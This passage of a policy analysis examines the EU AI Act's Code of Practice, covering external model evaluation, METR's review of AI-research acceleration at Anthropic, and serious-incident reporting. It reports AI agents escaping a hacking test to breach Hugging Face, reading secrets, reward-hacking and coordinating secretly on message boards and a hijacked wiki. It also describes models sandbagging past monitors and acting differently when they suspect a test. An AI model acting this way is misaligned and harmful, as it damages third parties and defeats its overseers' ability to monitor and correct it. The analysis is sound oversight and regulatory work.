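The other exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it finds nobody, it can go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing takes eight weeks, so companies that release models as often as OpenAI does will need standing arrangements with evaluators.

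### How the requirement shrank

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) would have required more external assessment than the final Code. It proposed 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, including one solely on external assessment. Before releasing a model, signatories would have needed independent external assessments of its systemic risk, including model evaluations, unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final Code's safety chapter has ten commitments, moves the external assessment requirement to an appendix and limits it to model evaluations.

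Testing a model is only one step in assessing its risks. Under the draft, an outsider could also have examined the company's scenarios, safety margin and reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The final text leaves the company alone to decide what an evaluator's results mean for release, for example if a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks.

There are reasonable arguments for the narrower version. Article 55 requires no outside check, so a code meant to help companies comply with it has a weak basis for demanding a broad one. Judging a company's whole risk analysis also takes different skills from testing a model, and requires access to security plans and commercial forecasts that companies guard closely. The third draft's principles include proportionality, which means that a measure should not impose an excessive burden for what it achieves.

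The same principles also call for measures that are "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention", and the final text does worse on this point. Companies have the most discretion when they choose scenarios and set acceptance criteria, and the text no longer requires outsiders to see those steps. A shortage of assessors would have justified phasing in the broader requirement over a few years, but it is a weaker reason for dropping it.

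### How much access is enough

The Code requires "adequate" access but does not define grades of it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock and colleagues separate three things that evaluators need: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then propose three access levels:

| Level | Model access | Information |
|---|---|---|
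| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends inputs and sees outputs | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also gets some access beyond ordinary outputs | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings | Comprehensive |

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory, and the company's framework requires stronger safeguards if the model gets at least half right.

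At AL1, the evaluator uses the same version of the model as customers do. The model refuses 150 of 200 questions and answers 30 of the other 50 correctly, for a score of 15%. The evaluator can't tell whether this reassuringly low score means that the model lacks the knowledge or that it declines to share it.

At AL2, the evaluator gets a version of the model without safeguards and can read its reasoning. The model now answers 120 questions correctly (60%), which is above the threshold. In 20 of the wrong answers, the reasoning contains the correct solution, but the model then gives a different answer.

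At AL3, the evaluator can also examine the model's activations and retrain it briefly on similar questions. The score rises to 70%, which suggests that the model had been holding back on those 20 questions.

In this case, moving from AL1 to AL2 changes the decision, while moving to AL3 only refines the estimate. If the model had hidden its intentions better, by not writing down its reasoning, AL3 might have been the only way to detect them.

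Giving evaluators more access also creates more ways for the model to leak. An attacker would want a model with no safeguards, and every extra person or computer with access is another target. The Code tells companies to take this risk into account and lets them apply their rules on insider threats, such as background checks, to outside evaluators. Companies can also have evaluators work on company premises and equipment to keep the model on site.

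Evaluators can also take security precautions. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures weaken the case for keeping evaluators at AL1 when the company's own staff already work with the unguarded model, although they do not remove the security risk.

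### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work several times before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning.

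The new study examined the company as a whole. Anthropic uses Claude to help build the next version of Claude, and if this speeds up research enough, dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards. The Code treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, but no test of a single model can measure how fast a company's research is progressing.

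The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". The access covered metrics from several stages of training, the computing power used in each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up.

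METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews, and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Of Charnock's three components, METR had a great deal of information and plenty of time but no model access. For this question that was mostly the right choice, because a few more benchmark runs would have added little to years of internal data. But it meant METR relied on Anthropic's figures being accurate.

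### What METR concluded

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a gradable result) about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report these estimates:

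| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall pace compared with the earlier period | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team |
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
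| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

The figure of two is more uncertain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase. To explain why the figure across all developers is lower, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

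METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave this estimate little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for the training run.

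On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had published the risk report in August. METR agreed with the report that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

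METR could make this criticism because it had read a private version of the risk report. In public, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, as Brinsa reports, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". It also described the estimate as more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was not false. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

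The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI must be a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She saw only the public version and concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

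METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that the equivalent section of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. Its redactions did not change METR's main conclusions, but they removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that they included the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration from continuing. That analysis would be especially useful for predicting how fast AI will improve over the next year.

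In return, the agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because if AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing those details could make the problem worse. Withholding them also benefits Anthropic commercially, since they are valuable trade secrets.

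A regulator could avoid much of this problem. The AI Office does not compete with Anthropic and must keep trade secrets confidential, so the reason for the redactions would apply much less to it. Providers already submit Model Reports to the AI Office on this basis.

### Neither an EU evaluation nor an audit

Neither of METR's November documents appears to have had an EU purpose. In the review, METR measured Anthropic against the company's own threshold, and it wrote the assessment to inform the public about the pace of AI research. METR separately provides technical assistance to the European AI Office.

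Anthropic could still use the findings in a Model Report, since evidence about automated AI research is relevant to loss of control. But the findings would be a poor substitute for an external evaluation under Appendix 3.5, because METR did not test a particular model or its safeguards.

Nor did METR carry out an audit. It has explained in the past that it did not mean to claim to have audited anything.

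| | External evaluation under the Code | METR's assessment | METR's review of the risk report | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the model do, and do its safeguards work? | How fast is Anthropic improving its models, and why? | Are Anthropic's claims about automated research sound? | Did the company meet stated requirements? |
| Main evidence | Tests of the model | Internal data and interviews | The private report and other internal data | Records, interviews and checks of procedures |
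| Result | Test results and their interpretation | An estimate with a wide range | Agreement on some claims and disagreement on others | A formal opinion |

METR's review of the risk report comes closest to an audit, because it compared Anthropic's claims with the company's records. But it covered only one section of one report. An auditor would also have to check whether the records were complete, and would normally have a right to see them, whereas METR had only the access Anthropic agreed to give.

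### Who pays, who publishes and who can talk

The qualifications in Appendix 3.5 cover expertise, security and confidentiality, but not financial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the stricter condition that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this condition. It is funded by donations, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Anthropic did not pay for the acceleration study, but it did supply free tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

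Access is a bigger source of dependence than money. An evaluator that specialises in unreleased models has little to work on if companies stop giving it access, and that could discourage harsh conclusions. METR's record is some evidence against this worry, since it publicly criticised the February risk report and then received deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can still require the redaction of some sensitive findings.

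Anthropic can also decide which evaluators do not get access. In September, it released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Code would not have prevented this, because it requires signatories to find a qualified evaluator but lets them choose which one.

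Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the two sides disagree about the reason. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

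Korbak linked his dismissal to METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to their joint letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

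The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to discipline someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with an invited evaluator. But employees at any AI company may now hesitate before they tell an evaluator something awkward, and METR's study of Anthropic relied heavily on interviews. The Code offers them little reassurance, because its section on risk culture bars signatories from retaliating against staff who give information about systemic risks to the authorities, and METR is not an authority. A simple improvement would be to agree in writing, before the work begins, on what staff may tell the evaluator.

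### Models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator with full access and complete independence can get misleading results if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation might give the model an opportunity to deceive someone.

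A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested, dismiss it and carry on as usual, so this figure does not mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. But the figure leaves very few cases in which the model showed no suspicion. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the model treats tests and real work alike, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. If only the 40 runs in which it showed no suspicion are informative, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

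The effect can also distort nonzero results. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of real tasks but only 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, the evaluator would measure a rate of about 0.14%, roughly a seventh of the true one. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic has published a related measurement of how often its models treat a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. Using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, it found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection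 is fair, because readers need that estimate to know how far to discount the test results.

Experiments on other models suggest that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes tests in which removing a model's awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Capability tests can also understate what a model can do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to, could deliberately underperform in ways that escaped even monitors designed to catch this.

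Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an earlier Claude model that had tried to attack real people during a security test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators take such behaviour seriously even when the model believes it is in a simulation. A model that attacks because it wrongly thinks nothing is real would also be dangerous in real use.

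METR's study of Anthropic largely avoids the problem, because staff interviews and computing records do not change when a model suspects a test. The external evaluations in the Code remain vulnerable to it, and testers can do little about it without deeper access to the model. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues for such access for this reason, including white-box access. With white-box access, evaluators could suppress a model's awareness of the test, repeat the same tasks and report both results. The AI Office could reasonably expect that comparison in the Model Report of any company whose case for release depends on good behaviour in tests.

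## Reporting a serious incident: the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and OpenAI reported this one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that only the EU and China had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

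### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires the report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Act is more specific about which events count.

Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
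- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad. A model that helps a criminal plan an attack can be involved in a serious incident even though a person carried out the attack. But the harm has to happen, so if a model took over a hospital's computers and staff regained control before any patient suffered, the provider might have nothing to report. The Act doesn't explain how bad harm must be to count as serious, and DLA Piper notes that businesses have criticised the vague terms.

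The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, while Article 55 covers models. This mismatch should rarely matter, because a model can do little harm until someone runs it as part of a system, such as an agent that uses software tools.

More importantly, the list doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. Under the Act alone, a breach counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four listed results, such as serious harm to property. The Code goes further and sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

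### Tracking and reporting under Commitment 9

Commitment 9 of the Code covers a model's whole life, including before release. Signatories must look for incidents by reviewing sources such as media reports, police reports and incident databases, and by telling users and companies that build on their models how to report a problem. The Code also lists ways to monitor a model after release, including watching public forums and software repositories, as Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

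The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the Code's limits:

| What the incident led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
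| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a break-in, probably because a break-in can spread within hours and an early warning helps other companies protect themselves. It can take longer to find out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

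The period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, without proof. The first report can have gaps, as long as the signatory records what is missing. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. It must keep its records for at least five years.

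The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* says the template's fields match the information in Commitment 9. A provider can use the template to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c). act legal thinks it should have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which seems reasonable because one incident can produce several reports.

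The Commission also stated that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Code contains a similar statement. This matters most in borderline cases, where a company might otherwise stay silent to avoid looking guilty. But the statement does not give the company immunity. The Commission can still investigate what a report reveals, and the statement does not bind authorities outside the EU. In August, the attorney general of Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). A company's lawyers will consider such investigations before they report an incident to the Commission.

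### The breach and the warnings before it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models ran with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Most of the harmful activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

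The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each one. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. Agents that were stuck on these looked for answers outside the test environment. They also exchanged messages and divided up work, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Some refused to join in. Many of the others had already found the answers by cheating but carried on for days because they wrongly believed that the grading system required more, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

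OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents moving through OpenAI's network. Sabin reports that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage of an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed testing. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating. By 8 July, the agents had internet access again.

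The attack on Hugging Face began around 10 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and some internal data. Much of this took less than 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the models had accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident.

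The agents then broke further into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, as described in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its role on 21 July.

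OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation the same day. OpenAI concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also found that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but its earlier monitors did not cover these tests.

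Commitment 9 lists nine items of information for a serious incident. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the company can add the last two later. OpenAI's report to the AI Office is not public, but the company's published accounts cover most of the same ground:

| Item | When due | What is public about the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | First report | About 10 to 13 July at Hugging Face, and until 19 July inside OpenAI |
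| Harm and victims | First report | Compromised servers, credentials and private code at Hugging Face, and access to accounts on four other services |
| Chain of events | First report | Agents left the test environment, looked for answers online and broke into Hugging Face |
| Model involved | First report | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
| Evidence of the model's involvement | First report | Extracts from the agents' messages and written reasoning |
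| Provider's response | First report | OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the research model, delayed training runs and tightened security |
| Recommendations to the authorities | First report | Nothing |
| Root cause analysis | Later report | Training had sometimes rewarded cheating, agents kept going on seemingly impossible tasks, and the tests lacked the usual safeguards |
| Related patterns, including near misses | Later report | The warnings in May and June, and access to a few accounts during other tests |

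The last row shows why the Code calls for more than a description of the harm. The earlier warnings suggest that OpenAI had failed to recognise the problem for more than six weeks. A report that left them out would make the breach look like a sudden failure of one test environment.

### Which deadline applied

The breach fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI had five days to report it. The two-day limit did not apply, even if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure, because nothing published suggests the disruption was irreversible. The 15-day limit might also have applied if the agents seriously harmed property or exposed personal data in violation of data protection law, but a longer deadline for one kind of harm doesn't extend a shorter deadline for another.

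A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, would have more room to argue that the breach was not a serious incident. It could point out that Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and that it is unclear whether copied code and compromised servers amount to serious harm to property. The Commission could reply, with good reason, that hijacking another company's servers plainly does such harm, but it would have to establish this. For a signatory, the Code's wording largely settles the question.

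Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. That exemption is hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, however far it extends to unreleased models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that Sol was a released product available in Europe. OpenAI found that Sol agents had copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so a model already on the market did some of the damage.

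It is harder to say when OpenAI became aware. The table shows when the five days would have ended if each date had started the period:

| Date | What OpenAI staff knew | Five days later |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were moving through OpenAI's network | 2 July |
| 5 July | An outage had led to a security incident | 10 July |
| 19 July | There was suspicious agent activity on OpenAI's network | 24 July |
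| 20 July | The agents had attacked Hugging Face | 25 July |

The first two dates came before the Hugging Face breach, so they cannot have started the period for reporting it. They matter only if the agents' earlier intrusion into OpenAI's systems was itself a serious incident. That is possible, because the Code counts the theft of a company's own model weights as a serious breach, so the victim can be the provider. By 26 June, the agents had administrator access to an internal service. But the staff who looked into the alert on 27 June did not think it was serious enough to stop a test, let alone tell a regulator. If they had thought it serious enough to report, the AI Office could have received a report eight days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

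For the Hugging Face breach itself, 20 July is the most sensible starting date. European data protection authorities use a similar rule for leaks of personal data, treating a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. On 19 July, OpenAI knew that something was wrong on its network but had not linked it to another company. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July did not by itself make OpenAI aware, because Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. The announcement might still have prompted OpenAI to check its own tests, and signatories to the Code are supposed to follow the news for incidents.

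In a large company, the start of the reporting period also depends on whose knowledge counts. If only senior managers' knowledge counted, a company could gain time by passing warnings upwards slowly. It would be better to start the period when the people responsible for investigating security incidents understand what happened. The start date here would still be 20 July, but the choice would matter in a case like the one in May, when one team had information that the responsible leaders lacked.

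OpenAI probably told the Commission in time. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed hacking incidents of its own, had both informed them before going public (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). For OpenAI, this means by 21 July, a day after it made the connection. But the officials said they would see whether they needed to "follow up more formally", so this first contact may not have been a full report with all seven items.

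Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* confirms that OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office but does not give the date. If OpenAI filed its initial report on 25 July, the last permitted day, it owed an update by 22 August. If the incident was resolved on 26 August, when the technical report came out, the final report was due by 25 October.

### The duty came a year before the fines

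OpenAI had to file the report even though the Commission could not yet impose fines. Article 55 already applied, and GPT-5.6 Sol was too new to qualify for the transition period for older models. Enforcement began on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's public disclosure. Until then, the AI Office could only "engage informally with providers", according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

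If OpenAI had reported in July but after the deadline, it would have broken the law without facing an obvious penalty. Fining it later for a delay that ended before 2 August would be legally doubtful, especially since the AI Office promised good faith towards signatories in the first year. But OpenAI could be fined for failing to submit the updates and final report that fell due after 2 August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

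Because the Code is voluntary, the Commission still cannot fine a company simply for missing the five-day deadline. It would have to show that the company breached Article 55 by delaying unduly. A signatory that took three weeks to file a report due in five days would find it hard to argue that the delay was reasonable. The AI Office has since opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

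### How Article 73 differs

The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and recruitment tools. The definition of a serious incident is the same, but under Article 73 the reports go to national market surveillance authorities in the countries where the incident occurred, which must then notify the Commission immediately.

The deadlines are similar to the Code's, except that there is no five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. A provider has 15 days in most cases, 10 days after a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. Unlike the Code's deadlines, these are part of the law itself, so a provider that misses one breaks the law.

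Article 73 also has useful rules that Article 55 lacks. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. The Hugging Face case shows why preserving evidence matters. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, it wiped the agents' first message board before its response team understood what the board was for.

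Companies that use a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider about any serious incident they identify. Under the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The draft also limits duplicate reports when another EU law, such as the one on digital resilience in finance, already requires equivalent ones. In that case, the provider uses Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

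Article 73 would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because a language model taking a hacking test is not a high-risk system under the Act. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it will probably lead to few reports until the main rules for high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus has postponed, take effect. For now, the Act's incident reporting mostly concerns the few companies with duties under Article 55.

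### Near misses and too many reports

The strongest complaint about the definition is that it leaves out near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The observations in May and the alert in June were OpenAI's most useful warnings, but neither clearly required a report because the harm had not yet happened. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the Hugging Face case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

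Another OpenAI case shows the problem more clearly. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, writing about 18,000 posts over two months before outside researchers found them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applied. Yet a regulator would want to know about agents secretly coordinating on someone else's website.

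Sources disagree on whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki case. The Next Web says it did, based on a Commission spokesperson's statement in early September. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it did not. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a formal incident report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The disagreement may have arisen because some outlets took a confirmation of the Hugging Face report to refer to the wiki. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face breach is the worst of its known incidents. That suggestion is less convincing if OpenAI did report the wiki case.

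Hennis counts three measures in the Code that mention near misses, covering the review of a company's Framework, the identification of risks and updates to a Model Report. Near misses also appear in the last of the nine items in an incident report. Signatories therefore have to pay attention to them, but the AI Office may hear about them only months later in a Model Report, or after a serious incident.

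A duty to report every near miss would go too far. Agents often probe the limits of their test environments, and most of these attempts fail. Suppose a company runs 100,000 automated tests a week and an agent tries to get around a restriction in 1% of them. If each attempt counted, the AI Office would receive 1,000 reports a week from that company, and a real company could easily produce more. Officials would struggle to find the few important reports, and companies would start to treat reporting as routine paperwork. A vague definition would not solve this either, and 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025), a consultancy's commentary on Article 73, warns that numerical thresholds could cause companies to miss genuine incidents or file many false reports.

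The right threshold depends on what the reports are for. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 lists several purposes, including spotting dangerous patterns early, holding providers accountable and letting authorities take timely corrective measures. Requiring reports only after harm makes sense for accountability, because a company should not face penalties over an attempt that its safeguards stopped, but such reports come too late for early warning.

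The Commission could therefore set two levels of reporting. Serious incidents would keep the present deadlines. For near misses, a company would send a short notice only if a model had got past a security control, such as by reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be offline. It could report failed attempts as totals every few months. A threshold based on security controls is easier to apply than one based on harm, because engineers can usually establish whether a model got past a control well before anyone knows the consequences.

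Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to file a notice by early June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Office could not yet have ordered OpenAI to stop testing. The notice would probably have helped most inside the company, because writing it would have required someone to explain to OpenAI's security leaders what the agents were doing. The people who handled the July outage would then have known about the message board.

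Such a rule would not have helped with the wiki until somebody noticed what was happening there. OpenAI's own monitoring did not detect it for two months, which is a good reason for the AI Office to take reports directly from outside researchers as well as providers.

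## Models still in testing: RubyGems and the Anthropic test incidents

OpenAI could hardly deny that the Act covered the Hugging Face breach, because one of the models responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. But OpenAI's technical report gave the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that only OpenAI used, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. If that model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the breach, since the Act exempts research and testing before release.

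Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may escape the reporting duty. The most obvious case would be an incident that involved no released model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all had other test incidents in 2026 that raise the question of whether the duty covers them.

### The exclusions for research and testing

Two provisions keep pre-release research outside the Act. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market, though it still covers testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(63) excludes the model itself, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. That definition has no exception for real-world testing. Anyone who argues that Article 55 applies to an unreleased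 model has to show that neither provision excludes it.

Both provisions stop applying once a company places the model on the market, and internal use can count as doing so. Recital 97 excludes purely internal processes only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

### The argument that duties start at release

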